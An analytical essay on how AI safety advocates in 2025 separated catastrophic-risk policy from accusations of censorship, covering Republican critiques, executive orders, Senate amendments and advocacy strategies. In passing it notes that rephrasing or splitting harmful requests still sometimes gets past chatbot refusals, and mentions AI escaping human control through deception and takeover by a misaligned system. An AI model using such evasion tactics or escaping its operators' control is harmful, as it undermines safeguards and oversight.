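# How AI safety advocates separated catastrophic-risk policy from censorship in 2025

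## What do "safety", "security" and "censorship" mean in this dispute?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes research on how AI models behave, tests that companies and governments run on a model before its release, and proposals for new laws. Many of its most prominent advocates worry most about catastrophic risk, the risk that AI contributes to mass deaths or comparable damage. That could happen through misuse, when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as by building a weapon or breaking into a network. It could also happen through loss of control, when a system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct it.

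Around the start of Donald Trump's second term in January 2025, many Republicans took "AI safety" to be a cover for policing speech. Kara Frederick, who had run technology policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation and later joined Trump's staff, called the term "radioactive" in some very conservative circles, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy.

Some safety advocates responded by separating the subjects. They argued about bioweapons, national security and competition with China, and left bias and offensive speech out of their proposals. Whether that was a clarification or a retreat depends a good deal on what one thinks "safety" originally meant, and people in this dispute have meant at least three things by it.

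### Three meanings of "safety"

The catastrophic meaning of "AI safety" came first. According to the June 2024 Axios article *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, the phrase entered use about a decade earlier among researchers who feared that an advanced AI would develop aims hostile to humanity. A different worry followed as AI moved into policing, lending and hiring, where a program that misjudged people by skin colour or sex could deny them a loan, a job or their freedom. OpenAI then released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022. A model that had learned from most of the internet would repeat the internet's lies and abuse unless its maker intervened, so makers added "guardrails" to reduce false, biased or hateful output.

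One user of a chatbot might ask for instructions to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen. Another, a manager, might upload job applications and ask the same chatbot to rank them. A third might ask it for a joke with a racial slur.

People who use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe want a chatbot to refuse to provide a recipe for a pathogen, even when the user rephrases the request or breaks it into smaller steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), both tricks still work some of the time. People who use "safety" to mean preventing discrimination want the chatbot to treat people fairly when it answers. If a manager asks it to rank job applicants, a refusal doesn't help, because the manager needs the ranking. A model that learned from an employer's past decisions may mark women down because the employer did. One way to check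 is to change only the name on an application and see whether its rank changes.

The slur calls for a rule against repeating a word. That is content moderation, the rules and filters that decide what a platform or a model may say or show, which also covers falsehoods such as invented claims about vaccines. The slur rule is probably the hardest of these rules to write, because a novelist or a history teacher may have a sound reason to use the word, and American law protects most offensive speech. Critics on the right call such rules censorship, by which they mean official or corporate pressure that suppresses lawful speech, and they count a model's answers as speech.

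"Woke AI" is a pejorative used in the same dispute for models that, in the speaker's view, favour progressive positions over accuracy, especially on race and sex. Axios gave the example of a company that adjusts its image generator so that it does not draw only white professionals, but overcorrects and gets a picture of America's founders as Black men. According to Axios, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, led an effort to redefine "AI safety" as the removal of such guardrails, on the grounds that nobody should teach an AI to say untrue things, however impolite the truth.

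Part of the technical literature routinely links safety to speech, so Republicans did not invent the connection. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) centres on hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation, along with attempts to trick models into producing them, and sets aside what an AI agent might do with access to tools. OpenAI's public writing blurred the word further. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of the company's language, found that talk of safety on its website increased fivefold in 2023–2024, by which time the word also covered a range of related concerns.

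The meanings also overlap in the technical methods. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes safety evaluation as testing whether a model will produce, for example, hate speech or instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Both tests examine the model's output, and a company can use the same kind of filter to block either type of content. An advocate who separates catastrophic-risk policy from censorship is therefore distinguishing between kinds of harm, and has to defend the distinction on that basis.

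The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They suspect that most people in the field would agree if asked, but point out that in practice the same people treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. They want this to change, partly because a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and who gets a place in political discussions. The definition is hard to fault as an account of harm, but in Washington it gives legislators who object to one part of the package a reason to reject the rest.

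### Safety and security

Engineers have long distinguished safety from security, usually by asking whether there is an adversary. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use the example of sending a message. Noise may corrupt the message by accident, and a checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal the error. An enemy who alters the message on purpose can recompute the checksum, so the sender needs a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but vulnerable to hackers, while a medical system may protect its data well but still harm patients through bias.

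Misuse has never fit clearly under either safety or security. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey of the subject, took AI safety to be about unintended harm and treated deliberate harm as a separate topic. Bengio and colleagues now include both in safety, which they define as a system being unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Their glossary defines security much more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code.

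"AI security" also gained ground in 2025 as a political label for AI threats to national security and AI-enabled crime. In this sense, it mainly means protecting the country, and only partly the AI system. The label fits the pathogen recipe very well but excludes the biased ranking and the slur, which made it attractive to anyone who wanted distance from both. Loss of control, which may be the gravest harm on the list, is harder to classify because it can happen without an enemy, when a system does what its operators never wanted.

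The choice of word also affects who sets the standard. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that safety is judged against the level of risk a society will tolerate, whereas security is judged against a policy written by the system's owner, and that by this test AI companies' published safety frameworks are closer to security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both ideas. English has two, so when Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI Safety Institute in 2025, people at home and abroad read it as a change of policy.

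### The camps

The catastrophic-risk advocates are a network of researchers, charities and donors that grew out of online forums about advanced AI and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good. Eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have joined them since 2023. AI ethics is research and advocacy on bias, discrimination, privacy, labour and accountability. Its best-known figures include Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, and civil-rights groups make many of the same claims. The tech right is made up of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump, among them Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who want fast development and little regulation. MAGA populists, such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley, support Trump but distrust large technology companies and worry about jobs, children and religious values.

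Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes mostly the same groups. (Justen works for a journalism centre partly funded by Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the catastrophic-risk camp.) Gage, in *AI Factions*, also lists what each camp associates with the word "safety": extinction for the risk advocates, discrimination for the ethics camp, and the protection of children for the MAGA base. The tech right associates it with regulatory capture, meaning rules that established companies welcome because the rules keep out smaller rivals. A conservative objection to "safety" may therefore be about speech, market power or both, and a promise to leave speech alone addresses only the concern about speech.

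Relations between the risk and ethics camps were poor well before 2025. The ethics side complains that safety researchers claim to protect humanity but define their field to exclude discrimination. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure this by having a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, using titles and abstracts. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race. The method partly explains the low count, because each paper went into a single category and Silva's definitions placed discrimination under ethics, so a paper chiefly about racial harm was very unlikely to be classified as safety. But safety papers could still have mentioned race in passing.

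### Two forms of the strategy

Advocates could separate catastrophic risk from censorship in two ways. They could say outright that their policy was not about bias or speech, or they could leave those subjects out, for example by supporting a bill that covered mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure but had no clause on discrimination or content.

An explicit disclaimer is easy to find and quote. It may reassure a suspicious Republican, but a civil-rights group may take it to mean that the group's concerns do not count. Omitting a subject without comment gives less offence, but a critic can still suspect that it will come back later.

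Omissions are also much harder to interpret as evidence, because people leave things out for many reasons. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report is narrower than the 2025 edition, which addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They say they focused on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to other assessments, including a United Nations panel, and that may be the whole explanation. Company frameworks are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before the second Trump administration, and Silva finds that such documents generally concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's include discrimination. Hinton also said in 2023 that machines much smarter than people were a more serious threat to humanity than bias. The narrow view of safety existed before 2025,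 so silence about bias in a document from that year is weak evidence of a political calculation unless somebody involved has described one.

The vocabulary that replaced talk of bias and speech was not neutral either. Justen observes that nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", but safety advocates use that aim to argue for strict controls on chip exports, while the tech right uses it to argue for selling the chips. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) goes further, arguing that a race with China and a call for caution imply opposite policies, since a country in a race has every reason to move as fast as it can.

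### Timeline

- 2 November 2023: During the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, the British government announces its AI Safety Institute (AISI). The United States founds a body of the same name (US AISI) at about the same time.
- November 2024: Trump wins the US presidential election.
- January 2025: Trump takes office and replaces Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with one on "removing barriers" to American leadership.
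- February 2025: Vice President JD Vance tells the AI Action Summit in Paris that he has come to discuss opportunity and not safety. On 14 February Britain renames AISI the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The US Department of Commerce renames the US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump signs an executive order barring "woke AI" from federal purchasing.
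- December 2025: Trump signs an order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- February 2026: Bengio and colleagues publish the second *International AI Safety Report*, and India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- November 2026: Americans vote in midterm elections, in a cycle for which AI-industry political committees and nonprofits had raised more than $185 million, by Gage's count.

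## Why did many Republicans come to see AI safety as censorship?

Donald Trump linked AI policy to censorship early. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he spoke about it at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Trump promised that on the first day of a new term he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The best-known evidence for the charge came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini generated pictures of Black founding fathers. Google's explanation did not involve the government, but the episode showed that a company could change how a model depicted history for social reasons, and that users might notice only when the result was absurd.

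By trying to redefine "safety", Elon Musk brought the same complaint into the argument over what the word meant. Axios observed that anyone who thinks censorship is more dangerous than hate speech can call removing guardrails a form of safety, but added that Musk had been willing to restrict critics on X, his social network. In July the Republican Party put Trump's pledge to repeal Biden's order into its platform. The party said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" and promised to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", according to Fortune (2024).

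### Cruz and the Senate markup

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas put the slogan into legislative text. On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee, where Democrats had a majority and Cruz was the senior Republican, met to amend and vote on a group of AI bills. The most important, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have established the US AISI in law. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. MeriTalk pointed out that the institute's future was in doubt because it rested on an executive order that the next president could cancel.

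Cruz's opening statement, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, was mainly about regulatory capture. Cruz argued that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products, which he called "all theoretical", and that their companies then place former employees in government to write the rules. He said they applaud the creation of a new bureaucracy to protect the public from disinformation, bias, climate change and the annihilation of the human race because it would also shield them from smaller competitors.

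Speech is a minor theme here, but Cruz presented disinformation, bias and extinction together as jobs for one bureaucracy, so a listener who objected to the first two had little reason to consider the third separately. Cruz did accept that some risks were real, including cybersecurity flaws and fake explicit images of real people. His own Take It Down Act would require platforms to remove such images when a victim complains. That is also a content rule, but it protects an identifiable person and does not require anyone to judge an opinion.

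Most of Cruz's amendments failed. The committee voted 14–12 on party lines to block one that would have rescinded Biden's order, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO*. Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair, objected that the order was not in any of the bills before the committee. Another amendment would have required Congress to approve international agreements on AI, which Cruz feared would bring in European rules indirectly. It also failed, and Todd Young of Indiana was the only Republican to vote against it.

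Two amendments passed, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024). One restricted the role of people linked to large technology companies in making AI policy. The other, the "no woke AI" amendment, was described by MeriTalk as barring federal AI policies from including guidance that one race or sex is superior, or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Transformer, a news site on AI policy, quoted more consequential wording, which would require the president to prohibit federal guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should assess whether their systems affect groups differently. Under that wording, federal guidance could not advise developers to check whether a hiring model marked women down.

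The committee then approved the bill by voice vote. Without the equity guidance, the federal testing institute in the bill was close to what safety advocates would argue for a year later. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group concerned with catastrophic risk, praised the committee the same day in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024), but a statement written that quickly is weak evidence that the group had thought about the amendment. Winning the amendment did not satisfy Cruz, who told the committee that the bill would write a "radical AI Safety Institute" into law.

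### The House Judiciary report

On 18 December 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published the fullest version of the charge that AI safety was censorship. *Censorship's Next Frontier* argued that the Biden administration had tried to control AI to suppress speech.

The same committee had spent two years investigating how federal officials dealt with social media companies, so its staff expected officials to treat AI companies the same way. They had some grounds for this. In August 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote to the committee that senior Biden officials had pressed the company for months to remove certain posts about COVID-19. But two months before that letter, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court had dismissed the main lawsuit over such contacts for lack of standing, because the plaintiffs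 had not adequately tied the harm they feared to the government's conduct. The court never decided whether that conduct was lawful.

The staff next cited the administration's own language on AI. Officials had called on companies to advance equity, prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and reduce harmful or biased outputs, and the staff read these phrases as pressure to make models express progressive views. That reading is reasonable for a chatbot or an image generator, because reducing biased output means changing what the model says, and somebody has to decide what counts as bias. It works badly for a model that scores loan applications or reads medical scans, where correcting a bias changes a decision about a person and doesn't suppress any opinion. The staff's inference holds only if "bias" always refers to what a model says, but the administration very often meant bias in decisions like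 these.

The staff also pointed to federal research grants, including National Science Foundation money for software to help find misinformation online. These grants are probably the report's best evidence, because the tools were meant to help people judge and counter speech on a large scale. But grants for misinformation research are not evidence of why another part of the government wanted to know whether a model could help make a pathogen.

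Finally, the staff discussed regulation at home and abroad, particularly in Europe. They argued that a company that needs an official's approval will find it hard to refuse that official's informal requests, so even a rule that doesn't mention speech gives the government leverage over speech. They recommended that the government stay out of private decisions about misinformation and bias in models, stop funding related research, avoid foreign partnerships that lead to censorship, and avoid unnecessary AI regulation.

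This last step is the most serious one for safety advocates, because a promise to leave bias out of a bill does not answer it. Officials could abuse any licensing power in this way, even one limited to bioweapons. But the argument applies far more to rules that give officials a lot of discretion. An official has much more to bargain with under a law that lets them block a release than under one that requires a company to publish its test results.

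The report contained no case in which a Biden official told an AI company to change a model's answers and the company complied. In March 2025, three months after the report was published, the committee was still looking for direct evidence. Its chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies to ask for communications that might show such pressure.

Other House Republicans started from different premises. On 17 December, the day before the staff report, a bipartisan task force co-chaired by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 253-page report on AI with 89 recommendations, as Iyer and Hendrix describe in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024). GovInfo's record of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* shows that the Commerce Committee formally sent the bill to the full Senate on 18 December. The bill went no further before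 that Congress ended.

### From accusation to policy

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", Fortune (2025) reported. The new order directed officials to review everything done under Biden's order and suspend whatever conflicted with the new aims, but it did not name the conflicting policies.

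On 11 February Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris about opportunity rather than safety, the theme of the first such summit in 2023, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). His most widely quoted line was that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", which The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* put at the top of its page. Vance also promised that American AI would never become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".

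Vance gave two main examples of the danger to speech: image generators that had drawn George Washington as Black, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. He contrasted protecting a child from a predator online with stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. That distinction is fair, but neither the images nor the Act has much to do with catastrophic AI risk, since the images were a private company's mistake and the Act regulates platforms. Vance also conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window", a remark that Hodges (2025) quoted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, published in the conservative Daily Signal.

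Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, noticed a tension in the speech. Vance wanted little regulation, yet said the administration would ensure that American AI systems were free from ideological bias. To do that, the government would have to decide which answers are biased, which is the same power Republicans had accused Biden of seeking.

In 2025 Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, made the charge against the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on privacy and technology law. It had taken federal grants to support the "equitable use of AI" and joined the US AISI's consortium, a body of outside organisations that advised the institute. In a letter reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz wrote that the consortium asked its members to promote "fairness" and "trustworthy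 and responsible AI", but that the real aim was to build a regulatory framework that "could be used for policing speech".

Cruz's letter documents the Future of Privacy Forum's interest in equity very well. It quotes the forum's own press release on the grants and records that the forum later changed the release's title and removed the references to equity. But it says only that the consortium "could" police speech, and gives no instance of it doing so. It also conflates different meanings of safety, at one point describing the forum's support for laws on AI bias as an attempt to prevent "catastrophic events". The forum was not a catastrophic-risk group, and a Republican staffer who learned about "AI safety" from this letter would think the subject was mostly discrimination.

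### What the Biden-era policies contained

Cruz and the House staff were right that Biden's order included equity. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), opens by listing harms that include fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and risks to national security. The fourth of its eight principles commits the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights" and cites an earlier order on racial equity. The fifth, on consumers, mentions "unintended bias".

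The first principle covers safety and security, including testing, biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. It also includes a promise to develop ways of labelling AI-generated content. Biden's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a powerful general model that could pose serious risks, lists three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. These are catastrophic risks, and recognizing them doesn't require any particular view about race, sex or misinformation.

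Biden's executive order mostly instructed federal agencies, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. Its strongest demand on companies was that developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their safety tests. That requirement came from the part of the order about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while the equity provisions worked mostly through agencies and existing civil-rights law. Biden also listed the "chilling of First Amendment rights" among the dangers of misusing personal data.

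The two subjects were not fully separate, though. Biden's order defined red-teaming as attacking a system to find flaws such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs." The term therefore covered both testing whether a model would give out a pathogen recipe and checking its answers for prejudice. Critics who linked safety testing to the policing of output could cite the order's own definition.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework mixed the subjects more thoroughly. Congress had ordered the framework before Biden took office, and NIST published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It lists seven qualities of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, "with harmful bias managed". A supplement on generative AI followed in July 2024, days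 before the Senate markup. Its twelve risks include information security and access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with harmful bias, hateful content, environmental impacts and "information integrity", which covers misinformation.

At the markup, Cruz attacked this supplement for citing misinformation, environmental impacts and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases", MeriTalk reported. The supplement did include those entries, and the Trump administration later told NIST to revise the framework. But the longer list also had entries on weapons, which a senator could have kept while objecting to the ones Cruz named.

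The US AISI's work was closer to catastrophic-risk policy. According to MeriTalk, its initial work was to advance the science of AI safety, evaluate models, and write guidelines for evaluation and risk reduction, including ways to authenticate content and detect synthetic media. Its consortium had more than 200 members, with working groups on generative AI risk, synthetic content, capability tests, red-teaming, and safety and security. Of this work, labelling synthetic media is the most closely related to speech. Labelling removes no content, but people may still worry about a government helping to decide how the public tells authentic material from fake.

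The Future of AI Innovation Act was even narrower. As introduced in the Senate in April 2024, the bill would have directed the institute to study the safety, validity, reliability, security, capabilities, explainability, interpretability and privacy of AI systems. This list is close to NIST's own list of qualities, but it omits fairness. The bill's sponsors had therefore dropped the most contentious word three months before Cruz offered the "no woke AI" amendment, but Cruz still attacked the institute as radical.

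### Policy content or party?

If the content of Biden's policies caused the hostility, Republicans should have objected to the equity provisions and tolerated the rest. Several senators did roughly that, and evidently did not think that testing AI systems was censorship. Young, Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds all sponsored the bill to authorise the US AISI, and Blackburn's office advertised its passage under the heading *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024). John Thune, soon to be the Senate Republican leader, had his own bipartisan bill at the same markup, which his office praised for bringing transparency and accountability to the highest-impact uses of AI.

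The attacks on the whole order fit this explanation less well. Every Republican on the committee who voted on Cruz's proposal to rescind the order supported it, including sponsors of the bill to keep the order's testing institute. Republicans also promised in their platform to repeal the order, with no exception for weapons, and Trump did so. The repeal looks more like a judgement on Biden than on each provision, though it doesn't settle the matter alone, because a president can cancel a whole order and restore the useful parts later.

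The rival explanation is that safety advocates' ideas became suspect simply because they had worked with a Democratic administration. In a 2025 online exchange among safety advocates, one argued that advocates had taken technocratic proposals to the people then in power, and that Biden's adoption of some of them had created lasting Republican opposition to something fairly neutral. Another doubted that the opposition would last, since Republicans seemed to oppose whatever Biden had supported, but only weakly.

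A former safety lobbyist in the same exchange reported from first-hand experience that Republican staffers in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI and were waiting for the Trump administration to take an official position. The lobbyist attributed the opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject Biden's work publicly. This is one person's account. Congressional staff have reasons to be polite to lobbyists, and this lobbyist's strategy depended on Republicans being open to persuasion. But if those staffers had sincerely believed that safety testing was a censorship programme, they would hardly have needed to wait for the White House before forming a view.

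In *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the platform's promise "an unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone by executive order. The former lobbyist made a similar complaint from the other side, arguing that an executive order cannot have co-sponsors from both parties, so advocates who pushed for one had no Republicans committed to defending it. Others in the exchange replied that Congress seemed unlikely to act soon, which made executive action attractive to anyone who thought time was short.

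In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government review of advanced models before release, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had alarmed officials with its ability to find and exploit software flaws (NHPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. That favours the partisan explanation, since similar measures became acceptable under a Republican president. But the new order is mainly about cybersecurity and national security, as one would expect if Republicans had objected to the earlier one over equity, and models had also become much more dangerous since Biden's order.

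Most plausibly, each explanation accounts for a different part of the hostility. The equity and misinformation provisions explain why critics complained of censorship rather than just cost or red tape. Partisanship and a dislike of regulation that long predates AI better explain why the accusation spread to weapons testing, which had little to do with speech. If critics objected to the content of proposals, safety advocates in 2025 could write narrower ones and say clearly what those left out, but if the problem was partisan association, they would also need Republicans willing to sponsor them.

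## How did safety advocates make their case to the right?

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend), was early to pitch AI safety to conservatives. In November 2024, soon after Trump's election, its staff published *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which described the arguments they had been making to Republican lawmakers for months. They thought too few people were making this case. In a survey they had run earlier that year, fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers who took part identified as conservative. The rest presumably included moderates and libertarians, but the result suggests that the field had hardly anyone who could talk to a Republican office as an insider.

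AE Studio blamed both parties for the state of the debate. It said the left had "all-too-often conflated existential risk with concerns about bias", while the right was in danger of dismissing every safety concern as "woke AI" posturing. As an example, it cited a letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures, which five Democrats and no Republicans had signed. It suspected that a similar letter would have drawn signatures from both parties six to eight months earlier.

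The staff had met representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional aides and think-tank researchers. They began by explaining how little anyone understands about how models work internally and how steadily models improve with scale, then described security weaknesses at leading labs and Chinese theft of intellectual property. They waited until listeners had absorbed this before making specific requests. They reported that the Republicans would then propose measures themselves, such as more money for the US AISI or a role for the Pentagon in preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at all mental tasks.

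This is a company's account of its own meetings, without names or numbers, though it agrees with that of the former safety lobbyist.

AE Studio's requests also made agreement easier. It asked for a public and private alignment research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, together with light regulation. It said a conservative approach did not require slowing progress or opposing open-source models. Funding research takes nothing away from any company, so a Republican who liked the idea might still oppose mandatory testing. AE Studio also stood to benefit because it does this kind of research itself, and its staff acknowledged that they had at first hesitated to lobby for it.

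Other safety advocates gave similar advice before the inauguration. They expected national security, followed closely by economic interests, to dominate any AI regulation for the next four years, and suggested that new projects should at least not oppose those interests outright. Tracking advanced chips fit well because it would hinder smuggling to China and build the government's capacity to oversee AI. A treaty devoted purely to AI safety would restrict American companies more than others and offer the country no immediate benefit, so it was a poor fit. They noticed that Republican criticism of Biden's policies was rarely specific and often about discrimination and bias, which left room for proposals on other subjects.

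In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, submitted a comment in March. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Administration to Pursue Proactive AI Agenda* presented the comment as support for the administration's aims of national security, economic competitiveness and "human flourishing", a phrase that also appeared in the 2024 Republican platform.

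The fullest version of the pitch, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), came out the same month. It sets out a plan for governments facing superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. The paper treats superintelligence almost entirely as a matter of defence.

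### Security

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that advanced AI will largely determine economic and military power, so states will compete for it whatever anyone advises. They warn that terrorists could use the same systems to attack power grids or make weapons. People could also lose control of AI if they gradually come to depend on it, if one person deliberately releases a dangerous system, or if automated AI research advances faster than its safeguards. If all this is right, governments must control AI, as they do nuclear and biological weapons, to protect their citizens.

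Hendrycks and colleagues mainly propose deterrence. A state that tries to be the first to build superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it may either dominate them or lose control of a system that endangers everyone. The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, through strikes on data centres. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They also propose strict controls on chips and on stolen or published models, and more domestic chip manufacturing.

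None of these measures requires an official to judge an opinion. Hendrycks and colleagues also include loss of control in the argument by listing AI systems as a third threat to the nation, alongside hostile states and terrorists.

The House Judiciary staff warned that licensing gives officials leverage over speech. That warning still applies to a weapons test if failing it can block a release. Hendrycks and colleagues would make government tests mandatory but would not require a licence to release a model, because the best safeguards may change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead let developers choose their own safeguards, and would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause grave harm, such as making a weapon of mass destruction. This would remove most of the leverage, because a court would act after the harm and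 officials would have no approval to withhold. Officials would keep some leverage, since a company would still want the government's testers to think well of it.

Talk of decisive weapons may also make war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the dangers of advanced AI, because states that believe AGI will let its owner dominate everyone else have a reason to attack before a rival gets it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing an existing situation, not recommending attacks. They suggest ways to keep it stable, including inspections, agreed steps of escalation and data centres far from cities. Even so, their strategy relies on governments sabotaging each other's computers without starting a war, which would be hard to do.

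### Competition with China

AE Studio expected the new administration to want to win a race with China, and tried to redefine winning. It argued that an AI system that escapes American control threatens American sovereignty as much as a Chinese system does, so the United States has to be the first to build AGI that it can reliably control. It also cited reports that Xi Jinping, China's leader, takes the danger seriously, but warned readers to treat such statements from Beijing with caution.

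Their argument also assumes that safety work will not slow the country down. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. AE Studio hoped for negative alignment taxes, meaning techniques that make a system more capable by making it better aligned. It thought a Republican government would refuse to accept any significant positive tax, and admitted that many of its ideas were much more plausible if such techniques were found.

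Hendrycks and colleagues were less hopeful. They argued that more capable models become safer by themselves only in part. Better models make fewer common factual errors, but they don't automatically resist attacks or acquire good values, and their potential for misuse grows. The safeguards they discuss for automated AI research also slow development, because testing uses computing power that could speed it up and human review adds delay. A legislator who had heard both pitches could fairly ask whether safety required tradeoffs. In 2025 the negative alignment tax was a research hope, and a politician who supported safety because of it might withdraw that support if a safeguard slowed development.

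This argument concerns who makes the chips, who can buy them and who controls the finished system, so like the security argument, it doesn't involve speech. Its weakness is that the wish to beat China is also the usual reason for avoiding regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race as a game between two countries. In each pair below, the first number is the value to one's own country and the second is the value to the rival. The numbers show only how each country ranks the outcomes.

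| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own country holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Own country races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival also races. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who accepts these numbers will expect a safety rule to make their country lose.

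Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the numbers. They argue that racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including a takeover by a misaligned system and a war to prevent one side from winning, and that these would hurt the winner too. If the danger reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, holding back becomes the better response to a rival who holds back, and mutual restraint can last. They concede that racing may still make sense against a rival who is certain to race, but they doubt that China is certain to, and they argue that each country is more likely to race if the other does. On this view, a safety advocate who talks constantly about beating China strengthens the belief that a rival will race, which makes racing rational.

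In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, reported that the White House and its allies responded with one main argument against limits, the need to beat China. Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, which is coherent but hard to fit into a slogan. They want states to compete over chip factories and drones while deterring each other from racing to build superintelligence. They oppose a government "Manhattan Project" to build it because China would react. They also oppose a voluntary pause, which they expect countries to break unless compliance can be verified.

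### Bioweapons

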